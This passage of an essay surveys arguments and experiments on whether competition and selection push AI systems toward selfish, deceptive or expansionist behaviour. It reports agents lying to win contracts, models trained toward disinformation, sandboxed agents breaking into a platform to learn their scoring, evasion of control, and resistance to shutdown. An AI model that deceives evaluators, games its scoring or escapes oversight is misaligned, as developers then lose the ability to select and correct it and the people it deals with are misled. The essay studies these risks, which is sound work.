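Tomasik discusses Christiano's argument that altruists who care about the distant future have as much reason as anyone to gather resources, so selection need not eliminate them. Tomasik thinks this might preserve altruism as a minority value. But much of today's kindness comes from emotions that prompt people to help at once, with no plan for keeping power, and he expects competition to eliminate these emotions. Because he distrusts theoretical arguments for dramatic change, his best guess is that the future mix of selfish and altruistic aims will roughly resemble the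 mix among today's elites.

The same disagreement appears in online debates over whether competition leads to values that people would recognise. One participant concedes that competition does not reliably produce goodness, but notes that it produced some in human evolution. Cooperation might be a common outcome of competition, though it need not include humans. Another replies that people learned to cooperate with others of similar power, and that their treatment of other species is not encouraging.

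The reply fits the game with 100 coins, where the responder gets 40 only because the proposer would lose something if the responder refused. A chicken has no such power over a farmer. People keep more than 20 billion chickens at any time because the birds are useful, and most of them live on intensive farms.

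## Whether the argument carries over from organisms to AI

Much of the debate about natural selection and AI is over whether humans or AIs will end up controlling which AI systems multiply, as farmers control which chickens breed and how many there are. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will gradually give AIs that control. His critics reply that people breed AI systems much as they breed dogs, and can breed them to be docile.

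### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks starts from the premises that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and that competition between companies and between states may make selection a dominant force in AI development, whatever individual developers intend. By "selfish" he means behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others. If an AI does a job so well that its owner installs more copies and dismisses the worker, the AI counts as selfish in this sense even if it wants nothing. The argument is therefore mainly about behaviour, and applies to values only if wanting to spread makes an AI better at spreading.

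Hendrycks then checks Lewontin's three conditions. AI systems vary, because users give them different goals and limits. One company might tell its agent never to break the law, while another tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. Later systems resemble earlier ones because developers copy and adjust what worked, and even a model trained from scratch reuses old designs and data. Some systems also spread more than others.

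Being useful helps an AI system spread, but so does merely seeming useful. An office will probably keep an AI it needs to run its payroll for longer than one it can switch off with a click. An agent that only has to avoid getting caught can do everything a law-abiding agent can, and can also break the law when that is advantageous. Hendrycks expects firms that use such agents to outcompete firms that don't. He thinks competition has already eroded safety. People could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, whereas language models have abilities that surprise their own developers.

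Animals evolve to help one another, but Hendrycks doubts that the same mechanisms would protect people from AIs. Reciprocity lasts only while both sides have something to offer, and people rarely cooperate with ravens, which have little to offer them. Kin selection favours relatives, and humans are much more closely related to cows than to any AI. Selection between groups favours loyalty to fellow members and often viciousness towards outsiders, as among chimpanzees. A group made up only of AIs might also outcompete one that included humans.

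AIs' superior moral reasoning would protect people only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and AIs act on them. Hendrycks accepts that all three conditions could hold, but would not bet humanity's future on it. If each condition independently had a 70 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all three hold would be about one in three.

### Development as domestication

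The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions. They deny that selfishness follows, because dog breeding meets them too. They borrow Godfrey-Smith's idea of a "Darwinian space", which places evolving populations along dimensions such as how faithfully offspring copy their parents, how smoothly fitness changes as traits change, and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. A population can be a clear case of Darwinian evolution on some dimensions and a marginal one on others. Growing empires, for example, compete and differ in strength but don't clearly reproduce.

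AI development differs from clear cases of natural selection. Engineers design much of the variation, with some idea of what each change will do, and they can replace a whole design in one step. Traits also pass between lineages when companies borrow each other's methods. Most importantly, developers choose which systems to keep, and they can favour qualities that blind selection would eliminate.

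Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich reply that the difference is decisive for predicting which traits will spread. Biologists usually call a species domesticated when people control its reproduction. Breeders killed dogs that attacked people, or stopped them from breeding, and so produced many meek and obedient breeds. A cocker spaniel's genes are "selfish" only in the sense that they have multiplied by making spaniels appealing to people.

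Boudry and Friederich also deny that market competition must undo domestication. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety and regulators enforce it. Security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI has many more uses than an aeroplane and that its makers understand it less well. But farmers bred crops for millennia without understanding heredity, although they occasionally produced a poisonous potato variety.

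The airline comparison works best for harms that buyers notice and suffer themselves. A plane crash is public and kills the airline's customers. But if an AI agent wins contracts for its buyer by deceiving other people, the buyer benefits and may never find out about the deception.

Boudry and Friederich concede that a domesticated AI may still be dangerous, since an army could select systems for killing. They also agree with Hendrycks about AI that "goes feral", meaning it copies itself without human supervision and competes for computing time and money. They would expect many generations of such competition to produce systems that seek dominance and resist being switched off, which would gravely endanger human societies. They add that intelligent AIs might plan their own successors and so avoid blind selection. That could protect the AIs' values from erosion, but it would not make those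 values good for people.

### Testing the analogy

Borrowing between lineages weakens selection less than Boudry and Friederich suggest. Bacteria exchange genes, and antibiotic resistance spreads faster as a result. But borrowing also lets a useful trait spread without the lineage that invented it. If every developer can adopt a better training method within months, the method spreads, but this may hardly change the developers' market shares or the mix of aims they build into their systems. This is what we would expect under Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, which fails for methods that a scrupulous developer refuses to copy.

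Rapid AI reproduction would not necessarily produce rapid selection on values. Hendrycks imagines millions or billions of AI generations within a human lifetime, but selection has nothing to act on if the copies are identical. Selection can also act on something other than values. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes how about 10,000 OpenAI agents took about 88 hours to reach a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, and another 17 hours to formalise and verify it in the proof-checking language Lean. The agents tried many approaches and built on the promising ones, so selection acted on attempted proofs rather than on the agents' ultimate aims.

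In *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels challenge the domestication argument. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. They point out that farmers bred cattle and maize for traits that had no effect on the farmers' ability to control them. Developers, however, select AI for cognitive ability, and humans control other species because they have more of it.

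In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry answers that chess programs have far surpassed grandmasters without becoming harder to control. This shows that skill at a task need not bring a wish to escape, but a chess program has no model of its programmers and cannot look for weaknesses in their security. Dogs are a better example for his argument, because breeders selected them directly for obedience. Developers likewise train models to follow instructions, so much depends on whether selection for obedience keeps up with selection for ability.

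When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, anyone can copy and modify the model. Müller and colleagues think that the many users who do so resemble an ecology more than a breeding programme. Boudry compares them to the thousands of medieval farmers who bred dogs and crops for different traits, and expects such variety to make one selfish type less likely to emerge everywhere. His point holds where users' tastes differ, but when nearly all users want the same thing, such as low cost or persistence at a task, their choices together favour models that provide it.

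According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, any imperfect control will select most strongly for traits that enable escape. Suppose a security sweep deletes 99 per cent of ordinary self-copying programs but only 90 per cent of a rare, evasive kind. Each sweep then increases the number of evasive programs relative to ordinary ones tenfold. If survivors of both kinds multiply equally fast between sweeps, an evasive kind that begins as one program in a million will make up half the population after six sweeps.

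Boudry accepts this mechanism but expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. He argues that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts and that viruses often become milder. The myxoma virus did become milder, but this is only limited reassurance because the strains that became most common still killed at least 70 per cent of infected rabbits. Boudry also mentions that humans drove many large animals to extinction, but he thinks domesticated AIs would be capable opponents of feral ones. A reader of his essay adds that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more inclined to lick people than bite them, so escaped AIs might also keep much of their earlier training.

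It is not always obvious when a system has moved from breeding to natural selection. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, AI agents rewrite their own code, and the successful versions produce further versions. Boudry counts this as breeding because people chose the coding tests that decide which versions succeed. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to have a reproducible way to measure when a deployed system has become evolvable enough to need controls.

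In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One of Boudry's readers sees this as evidence of ferality. The evaluation group METR found in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring them. The agents were not feral if the test is who controls their reproduction, because OpenAI still decided which models to develop. But developers base those decisions on evaluations, so agents that learn to get around the scoring weaken the most important part of domestication, the developer's control over selection.

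### Selection for usefulness

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, goes further than Boudry and Friederich, arguing that selection makes AI the opposite of dominant. Organisms die unless they keep finding food and repairing themselves. Natural selection has therefore given them internal signals of what helps or harms their chances of surviving and reproducing, such as the bitter taste that makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry. Competition for resources has also given many of them a drive to dominate.

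A language model has no such history. It produces answers for people, gets its goals from their requests, and does nothing to restore its power if the electricity fails. Users and developers keep the models that satisfy them, so Heylighen expects models to be submissive. The danger he sees is sycophancy, in which a chatbot confirms whatever its user already believes. He cites cases in which this contributed to paranoia, psychosis and suicide.

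This is a good reason to doubt that a desire for power will appear just because a model becomes more intelligent. But a system can be submissive to its user and aggressive towards everybody else. Heylighen imagines an AI that tries to save its user's job by finding material to blackmail the boss, and he relies on ethical training to prevent this. Similarly, a perfectly obedient agent that works for a company determined to grow will pursue growth. If AI systems are selected for usefulness, whether expansionist aims spread therefore depends on the users. If the most expansionist users buy the most AI, these aims could spread through systems that have no ambitions of their own.

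Heylighen's account also fits chatbots better than agents. He notes that a language model is inactive between inputs. An agent with a long assignment, though, can generate its own next input for hours, and staying switched on and acquiring money may help it finish the task. Heylighen rejects the general argument that almost any goal leads to such behaviour, because no real system could calculate the consequences of every possible action. But an agent doesn't need to calculate them all to recognise that it can't finish a task if it is shut down.

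### What evaluators cannot see

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AIs that design their own successors while people decide how much computing power each one gets. Like breeders, these people can select only for what they observe. A system's long-run success depends on its whole line of descendants, so a program that triples its computing power once and then designs mediocre successors loses to one whose line doubles its computing power in every generation.

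Harris shows that if genuine ability and deceiving human evaluators both increase the computing power an AI receives, selection favours both. Suppose two kinds of system each earn 8 points for real usefulness, but one earns another 3 by hiding its mistakes. If each kind grows in proportion to its score, the ratio of the deceptive kind to the other is multiplied by 11/8 each generation, so the deceptive kind's share rises from 1 per cent to more than half in 15 generations.

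Boudry and Friederich objected that an AI that hides its selfishness from its breeders must already be selfish, so deception cannot explain how selfishness arises. But in Harris's result, hiding mistakes spreads whether or not the system wants anything. Boudry also argues in *What Does AI Want?* that a deployed language model has no stake in whether it deceives anyone, because its future propagation does not depend on deception. It would depend on deception if customers renewed their contracts, or developers reused a training method, because of false reports of success. Boudry is right that developers retrain models they catch deceiving people, but this selects only against the deception they catch.

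Lo and Zhao compare ways in which a population adapts after its environment changes. Under ordinary natural selection, it adapts only as its few well-adapted members multiply. Agents that pass on what they learn can adapt faster, and agents that also generate and test variants of themselves can adapt faster still. But if they test the variants against the wrong target, testing more of them leads to the wrong behaviour sooner, even as measured performance improves.

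Lo and Zhao build on Brennan and Lo's model, in which a type grows fastest if it chooses each action as often as conditions favour it. Suppose conditions favour one action in 60 per cent of generations and each success brings three offspring. An evaluator who mistakenly rewarded choosing that action 90 per cent of the time would lower the typical growth factor per generation from 1.53 to 1.12. Because the misdirected agents would grow more slowly than others, natural selection could correct this mistake, though perhaps slowly. It would not correct a mistake that harmed people without slowing the agents' growth.

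Rare faults are also hard to find. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that people will have to judge complex AI by its outward behaviour, which limits how well they can test for rare catastrophes. If a model fails once in 100,000 uses, 10,000 tests have about a 90 per cent chance of missing the fault, yet a billion uses would produce about 10,000 failures. Boudry accepts the point about outward behaviour but replies that dog breeders worked under the same limitation. However, identical copies of a model share their flaws, while a dog's hidden flaw usually harms only the people around that dog. Boudry does support a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

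### What buyers and governments reward

Recent choices by American companies give some evidence of what buyers want. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) describes a report of 20 November by the Republican chairs of two US House committees. They found that start-ups and large companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, are adopting Chinese models with downloadable weights. These models are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The chairs consider them a security risk and want to bar them from federal contract work.

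The choice is reasonable for a company, which saves money and can adapt the model to its own needs. Low cost and adaptability have no obvious connection with expansionist values, so this evidence gives little direct support to Hendrycks's prediction of power-seeking AI. It gives more support to his expectation that systems that are hard to remove will last longer, since the chairs warn that removing the models later would take years. It also suggests that concern about hidden traits has not outweighed price for these buyers.

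Governments also select among AI companies, as the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic shows. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September.

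The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the appeals court majority accepted the government's security argument that Anthropic could influence the models it supplied. In August a federal court in California had found a parallel designation under another law to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

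The designation penalised a developer that had insisted on limits, so it is some evidence of selection against cautious values. But the government's argument was about control, and a state that wants no supplier to restrict how it uses its tools is practising domestication in Boudry and Friederich's sense. If the state succeeds, military AI will be as expansionist or as restrained as the people who command it. The case also involves only one government, which is an unusual buyer, and a hospital or a bank might well prefer a supplier with firm limits.

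### Institutions that need people less

The selectors may also change. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions lose a reason to look after people, even if no AI ever seeks power. People also lose some of their leverage, because strikes and refusals to serve no longer stop anything. Companies that have grown rich through automation can then lobby for laws that speed it up.

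Competition could make this worse. Suppose two automated economies each earn a continuously compounded return of 50 per cent a year. The first spends a tenth of its return on citizens whose work it no longer needs, while the second reinvests everything. The first economy's share of their combined wealth would fall from half to 1 per cent in about 92 years. At a return of 5 per cent, the same fall would take about 920 years. In this example, selection favours growth over human welfare, and it acts on institutions rather than individual AIs.

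Pensioners are a partial counterexample, because democracies support them even though most no longer work. They have votes, savings and relatives, and many workers expect to become pensioners themselves. *Gradual Disempowerment* gives reasons to expect such protections to weaken, but no date or probability. Domestication therefore depends on people remaining able to act as breeders, and they could lose that ability without any AI going feral.

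### Organisms, firms and AI systems compared

The figure for DNA in the table comes from Boudry and Friederich. Copying a finished AI model is very different from training its successor, which may resemble it much less than a child resembles its parent.

| | Organisms | Firms | AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Mutation and, in many species, sex | Plans, accidents and borrowed ideas | Design by people and AIs, training and customisation |
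| Fidelity of copying | Usually at most 1 error per 10 billion DNA base pairs copied | Low, because staff, owners and habits change | Nearly perfect for copies, much lower for redesigned successors |
| Speed | Minutes to decades per generation | Years to decades | Minutes for a copy, often months for a major new model |
| Selector | The environment, or a breeder | Customers, investors and regulators | Developers, buyers and governments, or the environment if AIs copy themselves unsupervised |

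An AI system that escaped its owner's control would keep its speed and copying fidelity, and would lose only its breeder.

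## Models and experiments with populations of AI agents

Hendrycks and his critics argued mostly by comparing AI with dogs, viruses and companies. Since late 2025, researchers have also tested how competition affects small populations of language-model agents. The researchers can copy an agent's instructions with small changes, much as cells copy genes.

### A market for arithmetic

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) had 20 agents sell answers to problems that involved multiplying five-digit numbers. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each task. Every agent began with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for each answer, right or wrong. An agent left the market when its balance fell below zero, and its replacement received a reworded copy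 of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. Claude reworded the prompts without any information about the market. No agent received the payment rules or any feedback on its performance.

In the accuracy market, each wrong answer brought a fine of 500, so an agent had to be right 80 per cent of the time to break even. In the token market, there was no fine for mistakes, but agents paid one unit for every token (word fragment) they wrote, so an agent that wrote more than 100 tokens per answer lost money. As a control, Pilgrim and colleagues ran a version without money, in which they removed two agents at random every round. They ran each version ten times, for 25 rounds each time.

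| | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Token market | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Random removal | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The token market made the agents much worse at arithmetic, although it neither rewarded nor punished mistakes, because accuracy and length are correlated traits, which change together under selection because they share a cause. A model that writes out its intermediate steps is more likely to get a long multiplication right, and across all 1,751 agents the correlation between tokens and accuracy was 0.82. The agents that wrote long answers were mostly the accurate ones, and they left fewer copies, so in Price's equation accuracy had a negative covariance with the number of copies. Surviving prompts in the token market included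 "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory", while those in the accuracy market included instructions to work step by step and double-check.

Rewording could have changed the prompts even without selection, so the markets need to be compared with the control. Accuracy in the control either stayed the same or drifted upwards, so selection in the token market must have worked against any such drift. Answers grew longer in the accuracy market, but they were not clearly longer than those in the control, so selection may explain little of the increase.

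The agents in the token market were selfish in Hendrycks's sense, because they spread at their customers' expense, but none of them wanted to spread. Their success also depended on customers who never checked the answers. Pilgrim and colleagues accept that such agents would do worse if customers did check, and they did not test a market that charged for both mistakes and tokens.

Selection for one trait could also spread values that are correlated with it. Suppose buyers choose agents for their persistence at long tasks, and the training that makes models persistent also makes them reluctant to be switched off. That reluctance would then spread even though no buyer had asked for it. Caution could spread in the same way if it were correlated with reliability. In one worrying example of correlated traits, models trained to write insecure code also misbehaved in unrelated ways. Predicting what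 will evolve therefore requires measuring which traits go together in the models, as well as knowing which traits buyers choose.

### Winning customers with falsehoods

Unlike the arithmetic agents, the agents in *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) faced a rival and dealt with a client. In each of its 50 scenarios, two agents bid for a contract, each knowing its own true abilities, costs and deadlines. Another model, GPT-4o, played the client and chose between the bids without this information, then audited them against the truth.

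The bidders ran on six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max. After bidding, each agent reflected on the result and rewrote its instructions, and it carried only those instructions into later bids. Some agents received no guidance on how to rewrite them, while others were told to favour honesty or deception. No agent went out of business, and each rewrote its instructions only once, so the experiment shows individuals learning rather than a population under selection.

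When their instructions didn't mention deception, the agents told at least one falsehood in 84 to 94 per cent of sessions, even before they had rewritten anything. Unguided rewriting raised the average share of contracts they won from 6 to 37 per cent, and the share of their turns that contained a falsehood from 48 to 63 per cent. Many of these falsehoods seem to have been deliberate. Gemini's private reflections contained an explicit decision to deceive in 80 per cent of turns, and Qwen's did in 60 per cent.

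It is less clear that lying won the contracts. Before the agents rewrote their instructions, permission to deceive made them lie more but barely changed how often they won. Gemini won every contract after rewriting its instructions with honesty as the goal. But the experiment had no truly honest competitor, because even the agents that rewrote their instructions for honesty lied a great deal. Gemini and Kimi then made false claims in only about 40 per cent of their turns, but made more than five per session, compared with fewer than four after unguided rewriting.

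Ying and colleagues also tested the rewritten instructions in nine new scenarios. Gemini and Qwen won in all nine with instructions that favoured deception, while Qwen won in only two-thirds of them with instructions that favoured honesty. They conclude that deception is an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that a population of deceivers could resist a few honest newcomers. The experiment could not test this because it had no honest newcomers and did not run for many generations. Real clients can also remember who lied to them, which may make deception less successful.

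El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, changed the models themselves. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write competing versions of sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. GPT-4o mini played an audience of 20 characters and chose between the versions. El and Zou then trained each model on the versions that most of the audience preferred. In a variant, they also trained it to predict what the audience thought of each version. Selection acted on the messages, and training strengthened the tendencies that had produced the winning ones.

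Harmful content became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons between a trained model and its original. Some of the reported percentage increases are large partly because the starting rates were low. The largest was 189 per cent, for disinformation, which rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of Qwen's social media posts. Misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches started at 0.9 per cent and never rose above 1.4 per cent. The falsehoods were often small. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description gave no material, and another raised the death toll of a real bombing from 78 to 80.

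Falsehood did not always rise with success. Training made Llama's posts more popular while disinformation in them fell from 7.8 to as little as 5.5 per cent. In one comparison, misrepresentation in Qwen's pitches rose by more than half, but the trained model beat the original in only 50.08 per cent of contests. Training on winning messages can change a model in ways that do little to help it win. The trained Llama's persuasiveness also worked on people, who preferred its product descriptions in 520 of 925 choices.

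If all the sellers would rather tell the truth, this kind of pressure creates one of Carlsmith's negative-sum races, and a rule against false advertising would suit everyone. The pressure would select on values only if scrupulous sellers refused to use such a model and lost market share to sellers who didn't mind using it.

### Farms that share with people

The game in *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) centres on a choice that none of the agents above faced, between growth and something else. AI agents run 100 farms, half of which grow barley and half hops, so the farms have to trade in pairs to make beer. Each farm then decides how much of its beer to give to humans and how much to invest in expansion. Forty farms close every round, and existing farms take over the vacant places with a probability proportional to their investment. A new farm inherits its parent's constitution, a short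 list of principles in plain English that the agents revise after every round.

If every other farm gives away half its beer, a farm that keeps all of its own can invest twice as much as they can. Leaving aside chance and further revisions, selfish farms would multiply about 1.4-fold per round while they were rare, and go from 1 per cent of farms to more than half in about 15 rounds.

Farms that share can defend themselves by refusing to trade with those that don't, since partners can read each other's constitutions. But a farm that keeps sharing can drop this rule without penalty, because its partners check only whether it shares. Once enough farms have dropped the rule, selfish farms can find partners again. Chassang therefore also considers norm enforcers, which refuse to trade with any farm that is less strict about its partners than they are.

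Suppose norm enforcers give a share s of their beer to humans, and selfish farms make up a fraction u of all farms. Since the enforcers turn selfish farms away, each type can trade only with its own kind. The enforcers grow faster if

(1 − s)(1 − u) > u

The left side is the share of beer that an enforcer invests, multiplied by its chance of meeting another enforcer. The right side is a selfish farm's chance of meeting another selfish farm. If enforcers give away half their beer, they outgrow selfish farms as long as selfish farms make up less than a third of the population. Above a third, the enforcers' refusals hurt enforcers more than selfish farms, and selfish farms take over.

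Mutations will eventually carry a finite population past this point. In a simplified version of the model with 11 farms, one selfish farm among ten norm enforcers has about a 1.7 per cent chance of taking over, while one norm enforcer among ten selfish farms has about a 1 in 59,000 chance. If mutations are rare and equally common in both directions, the population shares with humans only about 0.1 per cent of the time, and even less with more farms.

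Chassang proposes "pragmatic" norm enforcers, which share with humans and exclude others only when they form a large enough majority, and otherwise behave selfishly. Under the theory, enforcers that would give away half their beer when dominant should give nothing until they hold two-thirds of the farms. A population of pragmatic enforcers and selfish farms would then spend at least half its time with pragmatic enforcers in full control. As in Buhler's argument, they expand first and pursue their aims later, but they wait for a majority rather than the end of the race.

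The table gives the results of simulations in which an OpenAI model, gpt-6-luna, made all the farms' decisions for 100 rounds. The figures are averages over ten runs.

| Constitution at the start | Beer produced | Beer given to humans | Share given to humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruists, who trade with anyone | 17,016 | 2,371 | 14% |
| Simple enforcers | 15,787 | 3,412 | 22% |
| Norm enforcers | 13,034 | 3,472 | 27% |
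| Pragmatic norm enforcers | 13,162 | 4,334 | 33% |

Sharing declined in all four cases. It stayed high for longer under norm enforcement than under simple enforcement, then fell more steeply, as one would expect from a tipping point. During the last 20 rounds, farms descended from the first three groups gave humans only about 6 per cent of their beer. Norm enforcement prevented so many trades that humans received hardly any more beer than under simple enforcement. Pragmatic enforcers did better throughout, although the differences between kinds of enforcer are close to the limit of what ten runs can detect.

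Selection may not account for the whole decline. In every round, each farm had a one-in-four chance that the model would rewrite one of its ten possible principles from scratch. Such rewrites would replace the original sharing principle in about half of all lines of descent within 28 rounds, even if every farm had the same chance of expanding. The differences between the constitutions are therefore better evidence about selection than the decline is.

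### Helping people as a form of insurance

Humans in the farming game give nothing in return for their beer, so sharing can only slow a farm's growth. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models AIs that sometimes need human help. A lineage consists of many copies, or instances, of an AI that rely on the same weights and infrastructure. In each generation, an instance either uses all its resources to multiply or spends a fraction c of them on a service to people. A failure also strikes the whole lineage with probability p, and its instances then survive only if humans restore them or the lineage can do so itself.

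Humans try to restore the instances that helped them, but they make mistakes. They restore a helpful instance with probability s and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they target their help. Helping people then works like the dormant seeds in Brennan and Lo's kind of model, because it slows growth in normal times but protects the lineage when disaster strikes. If humans offer no other reward, selection favours at least some helpfulness only when

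s > [(1 − p)c(1 + h) + p] / [(1 − p)c + 2p]

Here h is the lineage's capacity to restore itself divided by humans' capacity to restore it. Suppose failures occur in 2 per cent of generations and helping takes 10 per cent of an instance's resources. A lineage that cannot restore itself then gains nothing from helping unless humans' targeting is more than about 85.5 per cent accurate. The table shows the share of the fastest-growing lineage's instances that would help people.

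| Targeting accuracy | Lineage cannot restore itself (h = 0) | Lineage has a tenth of humans' capacity (h = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 10% |
| 95% | 15% | 4% |
| 90% | 8% | 0% |
| 85% | 0% | 0% |

With restoration alone, the share that helps can never exceed p / c, which is 20 per cent here, because insurance against a rare failure is worth only so much. Regular rewards can achieve more. If humans give extra resources worth a fraction B of an instance's normal yield, and target them with the same accuracy, selection favours helping all the time when

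(2s − 1)B ≥ c

If accuracy is 90 per cent and helpfulness reduces an AI's growth by 10 per cent, a reward of 12.5 per cent is enough. These inputs are only illustrative, since nobody has measured how often such failures happen or how much helpfulness would slow an AI's growth.

If prosperous humans restore every lineage equally, a lineage that makes humanity richer gains no advantage over the others. Unhelpful lineages get the same benefit without contributing, like the greedy fishing crews that share a lake with restrained ones. Samuel Butler thought that machines might treat people kindly because the machines depended on them. In this model, dependence favours kindness only if people can tell which machines have been kind.

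The dependence may not last either. As the AI population grows, a limited amount of human help is divided among more instances, so each receives less and h rises. In the example, once h reaches about 0.2, even perfect targeting cannot make helpfulness advantageous. An AI lineage may also do better by putting resources into its own repairs than by earning help from people. People may leave the checking to others, because they benefit from well-behaved AIs even if they did not help to identify them.

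Even if some helpfulness survives, it can be too little to stop the human population from declining. Lo and Zhao find that humans have some protection from elimination when AIs cannot restore themselves at all. As the human population declines, so does its capacity to restore AIs, and failures then shrink the AI population before it can eliminate humanity.

### What the environment rewards

Brennan and colleagues consider a different conflict, between finishing a task and following a rule of conduct. They treat these as the two actions in Brennan and Lo's model, so in each generation only copies that chose the rewarded one reproduce. Let q be the proportion of generations in which the environment rewards the task in a given situation, and f the proportion of a lineage's copies that choose the task in that situation. As in the original model, the fastest-growing lineage has

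f = q

If the environment rewards the task 80 per cent of the time, a lineage that always chooses the task lasts five generations on average. A lineage that chooses it 90 per cent of the time survives, but after 100 generations it is typically only about 1 per cent as large as one that chooses it 80 per cent of the time. If all copies faced the same judgment in half of the generations and separate judgments in the rest, the best proportion of the time to choose the task would rise to 88 per cent.

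When finishing the task is always rewarded, as in many automated tests, selection favours agents that ignore rules. The fastest-growing lineage never breaks the rule if people never reward rule-breaking. An agent that gives fixed weights to the task and the rule can go wrong even after good training, because a valuable enough task will outweigh the rule. Brennan and colleagues prove that an agent that keeps learning from its rewards eventually reaches the best proportion in each situation. They call this socialisation when humans provide the rewards.

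Later training can undo it. Suppose an agent has seen 20 rewards for breaking a rule and 80 for keeping it, and breaks the rule in the same proportion. After 60 more rewards for breaking the rule, the agent will break it half the time. An agent with ten times as much experience would need 600 such rewards to change as much, though even the first would make it break the rule slightly more often.

In the model, agents would become more expansionist in an environment that rewarded conquest and less so in one that rewarded restraint, so it does not predict a general trend towards expansion.

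### When cooperation spreads

Competition does not always favour aggressive agents. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) took a test that Richard Willis and colleagues had devised for two older models and repeated it on four newer ones. The models wrote strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. Each player earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each model wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies in response to three styles of prompt. Twelve agents, each with one of these attitudes, then competed. Attitudes that earned more points were copied more, until one had taken over.

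When the three attitudes began in equal numbers, aggression took over in between 2 and 27 per cent of runs, depending on the model and prompt, compared with the third expected by chance. Cooperation won most often in ten of the twelve combinations, and the neutral attitude did in the other two. Cooperative strategies earned almost 3 points a round from one another but stopped cooperating with aggressors. With the default prompt, GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies earned only about 1.1 points a round against its cooperative ones.

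Cooperation had no such advantage when eight of the twelve agents were aggressive at the start and random errors reversed a tenth of all moves. Aggression then took over in 52 to 77 per cent of runs, with an average of about 65 per cent across the twelve combinations. Selection hardly favoured either side, since chance alone would have produced a figure of 67 per cent.

The cooperators may have succeeded partly because the aggressive strategies were poorly written. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 criticised and rewrote its first attempts, aggression won 23 per cent of the balanced runs, up from 2 per cent. More capable models might close the gap further.

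Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, found that selfishness prevailed in larger groups. They simulated 512 users, each of whom chose an AI model and told it to act either selfishly or for the common good. Users tended to copy the choices of those who had earned more. In groups of 64, the population moved towards selfish instructions and low total earnings.

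In one of the games, larger groups weaken the incentive to contribute. Players can keep one unit or contribute it to a common fund, which is doubled and divided equally among them. A contributor gets back half a unit in a group of four, but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. The strategies could see only how many players had contributed, so they could not punish a particular free-rider. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a player can stop cooperating with just the partner who defects. The two studies also used different methods to copy successful agents, so group size may not explain the whole difference in their results.

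The choice of model also matters. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes in which agents could give resources to one another and the more successful half advised the next generation. Over ten generations, cooperation grew among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and declined among those based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Yet an OpenAI model was the most cooperative of the four that Zúñiga Bolívar tested. *Not a Monolith* (2026) reports that cooperation among Chinese models also varies by developer. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), agents propose and vote on norms for their group. Whether useful norms emerge depends partly on the model's existing biases and the wording of its prompts.

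These differences suggest that training before the competition has a lasting influence on what competition produces, which gives some support to those who see AI development as domestication. They also make it risky to generalise from one model to AI as a whole.

### From instructions to values

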